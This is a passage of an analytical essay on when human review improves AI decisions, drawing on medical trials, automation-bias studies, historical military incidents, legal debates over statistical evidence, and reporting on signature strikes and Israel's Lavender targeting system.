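The early evidence was discouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points around the average, a g of −0.23 means an average score 2.3 points lower.

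That was the overall result of comparing each pair with the better of its two members. The pair did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people (g = −0.54), but did better than either alone when the people were better (g = 0.46). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one experiment, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate at both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. To improve on the AI in the hotel task, participants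 had to be more than 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one (0.73 ÷ 0.27), and they fell short of that.

Giving people an explanation of the AI's answer or a measure of its confidence made no significant difference on average. This casts doubt on the common hope that a more transparent system would let reviewers pick out its errors.

Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If the law requires a human decision, this is the relevant comparison, and it favors using the AI. The Swedish mammography trial also supports using AI in that case, since it compared radiologists with and without AI and had no group in which the software decided alone. Many participants in the older experiments were students or online workers rather than trained professionals, and the AI systems were much weaker than today's.

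### Trials with doctors

Newer trials have paired doctors with better systems. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors written case descriptions and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The doctor and the AI each analyzed the case. The AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed, and critiqued each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answer, and others saw it only after.

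In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior specialists diagnosed each of 82 difficult cases of rare hormone disorders before and after seeing the AI's suggestions.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists judge tissue from 658 lung cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The pathologists decided, for example, whether a growth was malignant or where a cancer had started.

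| Trial | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87% | 82% if the doctor answered first, 85% if the AI did |
| Huang and colleagues, junior specialists | 35% | 57% | 48% to 56% |
| Guo and colleagues | 83.2% | 97.7% | 91.7% |

The AI helped the doctors in all three trials, but they still scored lower than the AI alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, that gap could have been due to chance. In an earlier trial with the same vignettes, doctors who used ordinary GPT-4 did not benefit significantly, although GPT-4 alone did about as well as in the later trial. Everett and colleagues conclude that the way the doctors and the AI worked together explains the different results. Among doctors who answered before consulting the AI, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted it, but fell in 8%.

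Huang and colleagues gave six other doctors the AI's output while they were still working on the cases. These doctors scored between 45% and 62%, and some of them beat the AI. One senior specialist scored 66% without AI. If the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found holds, this specialist would have been the best person to pair with the system, but Huang and colleagues did not test that pairing.

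The AI in this trial also had recognizable weaknesses. It tended to choose rarer or more elaborate diagnoses than the evidence supported, and it sometimes attributed high calcium levels to cancer when the patient's immobility had caused them. A doctor who knows about these weaknesses has one of Lange's grounds for doubting the AI and knows which answers to doubt.

### What the pathologists overruled

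The lung trial had no AI-only group, but its published counts are enough to compare the AI alone with pathologists using it. The pathologists made 5,264 judgments after seeing the AI's answer, which was wrong in only 120 cases. They gave the right diagnosis in 26 of those. But they were right 91.7% of the time overall, so they must also have rejected a correct answer roughly 350 times.

The reviewers corrected about 22% of the machine's wrong answers and rejected about 7% of its right ones. Their doubts were therefore better than random, since they were about three times as likely to disagree with a wrong answer as with a right one. But because the machine was 97.7% accurate, their review would have raised accuracy only if that ratio had been above about 43 to 1.

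This doesn't show that the hospital should dismiss its pathologists. The trial covered four tasks at a single hospital, which had also supplied some of the system's training images. In a separate study of new patients there, the same system was used to predict from the main tumor whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. It predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none. A pathologist who deferred to it on that question because it had succeeded on the other four tasks would ignore Lange's condition about domains.

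It does show that a skilled, careful reviewer who is better than chance at finding errors can still make the result worse. With a system this accurate, the hospital would do better to have pathologists overrule it only for specific reasons, such as a damaged slide or a conflicting test.

### Advice that doctors left out

The trials above mostly asked for a diagnosis, while *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) looked at what doctors would do for the patient. Its test used 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists rated over 4,000 possible actions by how much they would help or harm. Failing to order an essential test counted as an error, as did prescribing a dangerous drug.

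In an April 2026 trial, 101 American generalist doctors each wrote plans for six cases. They could use only conventional resources for two cases, chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and use anything they liked for the other two. They scored higher with access to AI than without it, but still lower than leading models working alone.

The chat records show that doctors who used the AI sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 as the doctors had used it. The doctors and the AI therefore had different things to contribute, and much of the loss came from the AI recommendations that the doctors left out.

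The scoring may exaggerate the gap because it rewarded complete plans, and a strict automated grader often counted an action as missing if a doctor had implied it without writing it down. Wu and colleagues also think some doctors may not have considered counseling and follow-up part of the task. But completeness matters to patients. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, so a doctor who reviewed only what a system recommended would miss most of them.

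An AI model can also do the reviewing. Wu and colleagues also had AI models revise one another's plans. A model reviewing another company's model did about 2.6 percentage points better than a model reviewing itself, although a weak final reviewer could make a good plan worse. Someone who defends human review for its accuracy therefore has to show that a person catches errors a second, different model would miss.

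Some doctors now conclude that human supervision may have to end. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarizes a JAMA article by Emanuel and colleagues, who think that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than either doctors alone or doctors who control an AI in five kinds of task, including diagnosis and prescribing. They make an exception for radiology, where they think AI alone has not reliably outperformed doctors. Nearly all their evidence comes from vignettes and simulations, and two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. The lung trial, which used images from real patients, is consistent with their argument.

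### Judging separately and breaking ties

In most of these arrangements, a person sees the machine's answer and decides whether to accept it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined an alternative in which a person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides.

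The earlier example shows why this might work. The machine is right in 90% of the 1,000 cases, and each doctor in 80%. The machine and the first doctor disagree in 260 cases. The second doctor sides with the machine in 144 of the 180 where it is right, and with the first doctor in 64 of the 80 where he is right. Adding the 720 cases that the machine and the first doctor both got right gives 928 correct decisions, compared with 900 for the machine alone.

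Two people who are each less accurate than the machine can thus improve on it. This is consistent with the track-record argument, which compares the machine with only one person. A doctor who is 80% accurate is right four times as often as she is wrong, so when two such doctors independently agree, the odds in their favor are 16 to 1 (4 × 4), compared with 9 to 1 for the machine. If the doctors were 75% accurate, their joint odds would also be 9 to 1, and the tiebreaker would bring no gain.

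Real errors are not independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Berger and colleagues therefore tested the tiebreaker method on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgments about skin cancer, colonoscopies, faked videos, rearrests and other matters. They paired people's recorded judgments in every possible way and worked out the decisions the method would have produced. In all ten datasets, the method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

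Using an independent tiebreaker worked better overall than having the AI advise people, because the AI was right in 77% of all cases and the tiebreaker accepted its correct answers more often. When the AI was right and a person had initially disagreed, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while the tiebreaker agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, the people it advised kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's error only 47% of the time.

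Berger and colleagues did not show that the method generally beats the AI alone. On average, the AI disagreed with the first person and was right in about 21% of cases, and it disagreed and was wrong in about 13%. The tiebreaker would correctly settle disagreements making up about 21% of all cases (0.71 × 21 + 0.47 × 13), almost exactly what following the AI would achieve. These averages cover very different tasks, so a particular hospital could do better or worse. The method would also need a second person for between 22% and 49% of cases.

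A weapon would need a different rule, because an AI's mistake about a target can kill. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker method was right about 12 percentage points less often than people who had seen the AI's advice. An army could instead require the machine and a soldier to identify a combatant independently before anyone fires. If each wrongly flags 10% of non-combatants, and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag only 1%. They also miss more combatants than either would alone, because either can stop an attack.

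Keeping the judgments separate takes care. In a sample of cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. The AI was apparently influenced by what the doctor had written, so its agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

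### Accepting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It would explain why reviewers miss errors, but it is hard to measure because someone who agrees with a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone.

When the AI was wrong in the lung trial, the pathologists' final diagnosis matched its error in 93 cases (77.5%). In 81 of these, the same pathologist had also misdiagnosed the case without AI. The AI seems to have turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one in only 12 of 5,264 cases. The 77.5% figure is therefore mostly evidence that the pathologists couldn't correct the AI on cases they also found hard.

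Automation bias seems to play a larger role elsewhere. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, describe a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors. These errors made up less than 2% of all judgments, so the clinicians still did much better with the AI. The researchers estimated that hiding outputs likely to mislead would reduce automation bias by 41.7%.

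Explanations may not help reviewers resist a bad answer. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice did not remove the effect. It also cites a finding by Umerenkov and colleagues that AI-written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

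People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. In the data that Berger and colleagues used, participants did this about two times in three when the advice contradicted them. According to epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues report that 75% of studies on algorithmic advice found some aversion to it, with the strongest aversion among experts. Leivaditis and colleagues argue that a surgeon who keeps ignoring a well-tested system without a good reason may be as irresponsible as one who follows it uncritically.

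The same person can show both tendencies at different times. She may defend an opinion she has just formed too stubbornly, and she may stop reading the machine's answers after approving a thousand correct ones in a row. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls the second problem "approval fatigue". The paper is about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and often ask the user for permission, but a soldier who approves targets all day could have the same problem. Short trials with a few cases per doctor are unlikely to detect it. A reviewer with approval fatigue may also get the blame for an error that nobody in her position would have caught.

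### What happens to skills

A reviewer who seldom works without the machine may lose the skill she needs to check it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

Some direct evidence comes from medicine. Berger and colleagues cite work by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% after it. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so the AI may not explain the whole drop. Much of the other evidence that Mitchell and colleagues present comes from office work, programming and student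 essay writing, and is less relevant to hospitals and armies.

Lange thinks his view helps preserve skills, because users have to stay alert for exceptions. That may work if exceptions are common. But if the system is right 98% of the time, a user who follows his rule will defer in nearly every case and get little practice at anything else. The tiebreaker method preserves skills better, because the first person always has to judge the case without help. A hospital could also handle some of its cases without AI. Those patients would get less accurate readings, so the hospital would have to decide how much harm to accept now to have competent people later.

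Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers before they tire, training them to recognize fatigue, and making software pause at important decisions. These measures sound sensible, but reviewers would have to become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones to pass the test that the pathologists failed.

### Petrov, the Vincennes and the Patriots

People who argue about human control often rely on a few famous incidents rather than on experiments. On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command center when the satellite early-warning system signaled the launch of one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that ground radar had not confirmed the launch, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Sunlight reflected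 from high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military planes also used. The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter, and the captain ordered it shot down, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack might have led the crew to distort what they saw.

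In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, a battery classified a British Tornado as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. On April 2, a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. A British board of inquiry into the first incident found that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed and that the Patriot's criteria for recognizing enemy missiles were too broad. It also found that training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system.

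Petrov rejected a machine's false report, the Patriot crew accepted one, and the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data. Supporters of more human control can cite the first two cases, and supporters of less can cite the third, but none is a clear case of a person overruling a machine that is the better judge. Petrov's satellites were new and had no record that justified deferring to them. He also had evidence that the system had not considered, and radar had not confirmed its report, so he had good reasons to doubt it on Lange's view too. Aegis supplied accurate data about the airliner but did not identify it as civilian.

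The Patriot deaths also show why base rates matter. According to a later review by the US Defense Science Board, friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1. Even if the system had mistaken only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, about half its alarms would have been false. Both the crews trained to trust the system and the commanders who chose its settings needed to know that.

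A single incident can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is. Petrov is famous because he correctly judged an alarm to be false. Knowing whether officers like him make warning systems safer would also require knowing how often they would dismiss true alarms, and there has been no nuclear attack to test this. Patriot crews also shot down Iraqi missiles in 2003, and no one knows how many would have got through if the crews had hesitated more.

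### From vignettes to combat

The medical trials provide numbers that these incidents don't, but they tested people in much easier conditions. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent more than ten minutes on an average case, and their mistakes hurt nobody. The Patriot crew had to act in a fraction of that time and believed a missile was coming at them. If pathologists can't find enough of a machine's errors to improve on it, soldiers under fire probably can't either, as long as their machine is equally accurate and the soldiers have no information that it lacks.

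Neither condition is likely to hold in war. A machine's accuracy may drop when the enemy changes tactics, which makes review more useful. To improve the result when the machine is 97.7% accurate, a reviewer has to be about 43 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, but at 80%, four times is enough. However, she may not know that the accuracy has dropped, and the machine's stated confidence may not drop with it.

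Vignettes also leave out much of what a person could contribute. The doctor and the AI read the same text, which already lists the symptoms that matter. At the bedside, a doctor can see that the patient looks worse than the chart suggests, just as a soldier near the white van may see what the system's camera can't. The trials therefore probably underestimate reviewers who have their own information. They are a better guide to how well an operator can check a machine's target on a screen, the kind of last-minute review that Santoro distrusts.

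Armies could measure whether soldiers who can overrule a targeting system improve its results, instead of relying on figures from hospitals. In an exercise, they could compare soldiers alone, the system alone and soldiers who can overrule the system, all on the same scenes. They could insert some wrong targets and count how often the soldiers reject these and how often they reject the right ones. Airports already test luggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags.

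## Whether it is permissible to kill on a probability

Suppose an army ran such an exercise and found that its system picked out the right person 99% of the time. Some people would still object that a percentage, however high, is no reason to kill a particular person. A puzzle from the philosophy of law makes this objection harder to dismiss.

Ninety-nine of the hundred prisoners in an exercise yard attack a guard, and the hundredth takes no part. No camera or witness can show which one he was. A prosecutor picks a prisoner at random and charges him with the attack. The chance that he is guilty is 99%, but most people think that no court should convict him. A court that convicted him could also convict the other ninety-nine on the same evidence, knowing that one of the hundred was innocent.

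The 99% probability is high enough. Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) cites a survey in which over two thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95% or less. Courts also convict on the word of eyewitnesses, who can be wrong far more than 1% of the time. So the evidence seems to lack something other than probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* treats this proof paradox as a key challenge to theories that explain legal proof in terms of probability.

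### What the evidence might lack

**A causal link.** In Thomson's example, Mrs. Smith swerves at night to avoid a weaving taxi and breaks both legs. She couldn't see the taxi's color, but Red Cab ran six of every ten taxis in town that night and Green Cab ran the rest. A civil court only has to find it more likely than not that Red Cab was responsible, and the chance is 60%, but most people are uneasy about making Red Cab pay.

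Thomson suspects that people who ask for individualized evidence want evidence with a causal link to the fact in dispute. A witness's report that the taxi looked red would count, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked that way. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would also count, because it would explain why one of them was weaving across the road. Red Cab's share of the taxis has no such link to the accident, but some statistics do have a causal link to the fact in dispute. If the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the rejection of a particular applicant.

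This fits the prisoners, because the 99% doesn't come from anything the chosen man did. But *Proof Paradoxes* reports the legal scholar Mike Redmayne's objection that bare statistics can pass Thomson's test too. For instance, one could say that a red taxi caused the accident partly because Red Cab had put so many on the road. Thomson also admits it is very hard to explain why a causal link should matter, since evidence that has one may be less reliable than a good statistic.

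**A connection to the truth.** Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, ask what the court would have believed if the facts had been different. They compare two people who each hold a losing lottery ticket. One knows only that her chance of winning was one in a million. The other had better odds but has read in a newspaper that her numbers didn't win, and allowing for misprints, her chance of having won is also one in a million. Only the second knows that she lost. If she had won, the newspaper would most probably have said so, whereas the first would have believed that she had lost even if she had won. The court is in the same position as the first ticket holder. If the chosen prisoner had been the innocent one, the figure would still have been 99% and the court would still have convicted him.

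Enoch and colleagues call this property sensitivity, but it is closer to what doctors call specificity, because it concerns what happens when the person is innocent. They treat it as one desirable feature of a belief, and it isn't enough on its own. The system with 90% sensitivity and specificity would probably have cleared any given non-combatant, so its flags have this property. Yet where only one person in a hundred is a combatant, more than nine in ten of those flags are wrong.

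**Ruling out the innocent explanation.** The philosopher Sarah Moss thinks that a conviction requires knowledge of guilt, and that knowing something requires ruling out the relevant alternatives. Here the relevant alternative is that the defendant is the one who stayed out of the attack, and the statistics don't rule that out. This account handles the faulty flags better, because the possibility of a mistake is obviously relevant when most flags are wrong. It is less clear about when a possibility stops being relevant. A witness who saw the prisoner hit the guard could also be mistaken, and if that possibility is relevant too, courts could hardly convict anyone.

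Philosophers have not agreed on how to explain the proof paradox. *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes* argues that three recent accounts, including one built on relevant alternatives, all fail, and it expresses doubt that any theory of knowledge or evidence alone can explain the paradox. But few philosophers conclude that courts should decide cases on statistical evidence alone. Ross describes that view as "heretical" in the recent debate, even for a civil claim against a bus company.

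### From the courtroom to the village

If a village held 99 fighters and one schoolteacher, all men who look alike from the air, a drone operator who picked one at random would have a 99% chance of killing a fighter. If the man were the teacher, he would have done nothing to make himself a target, and he could not have saved himself by refusing to fight, because the operator would have fired on the same evidence. A person becomes liable to attack because of what he is or does, and the 99% is only a fact about the people around him. This is the best version of the objection to killing on a percentage, because it applies even if the percentage is correct and the system is better at identifying fighters than any soldier.

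The comparison with a court has limits, because a court punishes people for what they have done, while an army tries to stop people who may kill tomorrow. Leaving a fighter alone is also usually more dangerous than acquitting a prisoner, since the fighter goes back to fighting. An army can therefore reasonably act on a lower probability than a court. But the village example concerns the kind of evidence behind the probability, not how high it has to be. The operator could keep watching until somebody picked up a weapon, just as a court could ask for a witness.

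### The duty to distinguish and the doubt rule

Under the law of armed conflict, too, a person's status depends on what he is or does. According to *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a British organization that scrutinizes weapons, those who may be attacked are members of a state's armed forces and members of an organized armed group who have a continuing combat role. Everyone else is a civilian and may not be directly attacked except while taking a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to defend themselves may not be attacked either.

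The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Article 48 requires each side to distinguish between civilians and combatants at all times and to direct its operations only against military objectives. Under Article 57, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if his status is in doubt.

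The doubt rule doesn't give a percentage. If any doubt triggered it, a soldier could almost never shoot at someone without a uniform. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood gives a more workable reading for civil wars, where fighters and civilians may dress alike and carry the same guns. Soldiers should expect to be in doubt, and should hold fire until a person does something that amounts to taking part, such as aiming at them. Some participation is harder to see, such as keeping watch for a mortar team or phoning in its targets. Wood says a cautiously programmed weapon would treat such people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. On this reading, the 99% figure for the village would not be enough, because it isn't evidence that any particular man is fighting at that moment.

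How much an attacker has to know also depends on what he can find out. Under a principle dating from the trials after the Second World War, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. Wood compares soldiers clearing a trench, who can hear screams and look at a wounded man before firing, with a pilot strafing the same trench, who can do neither. The law holds the soldiers to a higher standard. An army could abuse this by choosing weapons that give their operators little information, but Article 57 also requires it to choose feasible means that minimize civilian harm.

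Demanding better evidence can save many lives. *Double Standards* (2021) studied American drone strikes in Pakistan before and after the Obama administration required "near certainty". It estimates that the policy prevented 12 civilian deaths a month, and 320 civilian casualties in all. Casualties dropped about two years before the administration announced the policy, which is consistent with when senior officials said in interviews that they began to apply it. Something else may also have changed then, so the estimate is less certain than one from an experiment. But people made the decisions both before and after, so an army can evidently reduce mistakes a great deal without changing who decides.

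### Strikes on a pattern of behavior

The United States also carried out "signature strikes" on people it hadn't identified. In Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), the international law scholar Kevin Jon Heller describes the targets as groups of men who show characteristics associated with terrorism. He writes that these strikes made up the vast majority of American drone attacks, and he cites a Reuters report that only 8% of the 500 "militants" killed between 2008 and 2010 were top- or mid-level figures. That figure doesn't show how many of the dead were civilians, because low-ranking fighters can be lawful targets too.

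Heller neither condemns nor accepts all such strikes. According to UCLA, which reported on a talk he gave, he found that three signatures never provide enough evidence:

- being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity
- "consorting" with known militants
- traveling in a truck with other armed men in an area under al-Qaeda's control

Other signatures can be enough, such as guiding fighters, gathering military intelligence in enemy territory or supplying ammunition during the fighting. Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes* quotes his further conclusion that some strikes would be lawful only with evidence that the United States was unlikely to have before striking.

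Heller's division matches the philosophers' diagnoses fairly well. The adequate signatures are acts that help one side fight, which a man who had stayed out of the war would probably not have done. The inadequate ones are mostly facts about where he lives and whom he knows, which would be the same if he were a civilian. The armed men in the truck fit less well. Carrying a rifle is something they do, so it is evidence about these particular men, but in some places many civilians carry rifles too, so it doesn't distinguish fighters from civilians.

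In *Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012), Heller quotes a New York Times report that officials, when counting the dead, treated all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence later proved them innocent. This reverses the rule that a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt.

Article 36 uses signature strikes to argue against weapons that use sensors to select people as targets. It doubts that programmers can turn a category such as "direct participation" into a profile, because applying the category requires judging the circumstances. It also warns that profiles based on sex and age weaken the protection of civilian men. Both worries are serious, but Article 36 acknowledges that people intervened before and during every American signature strike, so the worst signatures were bad evidence even with a person looking at them.

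### Lavender

The best-known case of software listing people to kill comes from Gaza. Abraham (2024) reported in *Lavender* that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. The +972 Magazine (2024) investigation relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, identified only by initials. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' accounts, reported that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 on how many characteristics of a militant they matched. At one point, the list of potential targets reportedly included as many as 37,000 people.

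Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces passages reporting that, early in the war, the army let officers adopt the machine's lists without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or the reasons for its choices. One source called the officers a "rubber stamp" and said that they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to make sure that it was a man. They knew that the system made what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. Some of the people it marked had only a loose connection to militant groups, or none. The army usually attacked its targets at home at night, with their families present.

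The Israeli military disputes this account. In the statement Fortune quotes, it said it directs its strikes "only towards military targets and military operatives". Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a short summary of the reporting on Lavender, adds that the military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviews targets carefully before a strike. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what officers used the system for and how much they checked, and the public evidence on both points consists of conflicting statements from unnamed officers and the army.

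If the officers' account is right and the 10% error rate refers to people on the list, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 who didn't belong there. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. Checking that the targets were men would not help much. Even if half of the people listed by mistake were women and every real militant was a man, the check would only raise the share of correct targets from 90% to about 95%. In practice, most of the people listed by mistake were probably men too.

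The score also doesn't show what kind of evidence it is based on. A recorded call in which a man orders an attack is evidence about that man, while living on a street with many militants is not. A number from one to 100 can combine the two, and an officer can't tell which he is acting on unless he looks at the raw intelligence. According to the reporting, the army had the means to look for individualized evidence but didn't require anyone to use them.

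Because an officer authorized each strike, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, and a human was in the loop every time.

### Soldiers also rely on uncertain cues

One reply is that soldiers have never had certainty either. Ramos describes a battle in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. His Ranger platoon had been fighting for twenty hours when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

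The intercepts and sightings in this story were individualized evidence, not bare statistics, and Ramos had three sources that agreed. If each had been nine times as likely to report the enemy when the enemy was there as when it wasn't, and their errors had been independent, together they would have multiplied the odds that the enemy was there by 729. But their errors may well not have been independent, because exhausted men who expect the enemy from a certain direction are more likely to think they see it there, and a second team may confirm what it has just heard the first one report.

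Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos says soldiers judge which by inferring intent and weighing context. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes. His own case is poor evidence for this, since human judgment had every advantage and failed. The case does show that a killing can still be a bet on uncertain evidence when a person is in charge.

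A sensor can also supply individualized evidence. If a camera registers a rifle because a man is holding one, the rifle explains the reading, just as the red taxi would explain what the witness saw. The software learned what a rifle looks like from thousands of earlier images, much as a sniper learned it from experience. Enoch and colleagues make the same point about eyewitnesses. A witness who identifies buses correctly 70% of the time will be wrong about roughly 30 in every 100, and courts still hear her testimony.

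But evidence can be individualized for one claim and not for another. Mrs. Smith saw a taxi coming at her, which is individualized evidence that a taxi caused her accident but not that a red one did. A clear picture of a man with a rifle is likewise individualized evidence that he has a rifle. Inferring that he is a fighter, though, may depend entirely on what share of armed men in that district are fighters, which is a bare statistic. Article 36 insists that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make someone a target, even together with his clothes, gestures and location. Firing the rifle at a patrol would be much better evidence that he is a fighter, whether a soldier sees it or a camera records it.

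### Foreseen deaths and mistaken targets

War also differs from criminal justice in that the law of war lets commanders carry out attacks they know will kill innocent people. Wood stresses that commanders must attack a military target and keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. He uses these rules to defend weapons that make mistakes.

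In Wood's example, an enemy command center stands in a city, with five to ten civilians such as cleaners and secretaries working inside. Destroying it is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone that recognizes uniforms and weapons. The drone will kill all the soldiers, but it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so it will probably kill three to five civilians too. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the attacker is obliged to use the drone because it kills fewer civilians.

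A critic may answer that the bomb kills the cleaner as a side effect, while the drone picks her out and shoots her. Wood replies that the drone isn't an agent and so can't attack anyone. It carries out a process that a person started and directed at the command center. He adds that a bomb can't tell civilians from soldiers, so a weapon that can tell them apart imperfectly can hardly be worse.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and identifying the particular person or object. When an operator sends a weapon to find members of a category, such as enemy vehicles, nobody yet knows which ones it will attack. Sari concludes that the duty applies to the actual person or object and continues until someone or something has identified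 it, so the operator can't complete it when he switches the weapon on. The ICRC, by contrast, suggests that he must complete it before launch. Sari examines which parts of the duty fall to the operator and which to the machine, and does not infer that such weapons are unlawful.

For Wood, the decision that matters legally is the one to send the drone, and the commander has already verified the command center. For Sari, whether the cleaner is a lawful target becomes a question again when the drone selects her. The commander can't have answered it in advance, because he didn't know she would be holding a mop. Sari's view seems closer to what the drone does, since its software sorts the people in the building one by one. But Wood has the stronger argument about which weapon to use, because the cleaner is safer with the drone than with the bomb.

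Wood's conclusion depends on the command center being a lawful target whoever is inside it, so the drone's mistakes add civilian deaths to an attack that had a valid purpose. Many targeting decisions involve no such target. If the only reason to bomb a family home is that a suspected militant sleeps there, and he turns out to be a shopkeeper, there was no military target, and nothing offsets his death or the deaths of his wife and children. Lavender's reported errors therefore can't be excused as collateral damage in the way that the drone's mistakes can.

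### Turning down the more accurate method

Enoch and colleagues, who supplied one of the diagnoses, also offer some of the best support for using the machine. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children. System A convicts only on evidence that philosophers consider adequate. System B also accepts other evidence, but it convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues think choosing A would be a kind of fetishism, because it puts children at greater risk for the sake of a theory about knowledge. A later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, returns to the charge of fetishism.

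People who live near a battlefield could make the same choice. If one method of selecting targets kills ten civilians for every hundred fighters and another kills five, a parent would want the army to use the second, whatever kind of evidence it relied on. Anyone who prefers the first has to explain to the families of the five additional civilians killed why the quality of the reasoning mattered more. It is hard to see what that explanation could be if the methods really are otherwise equal.

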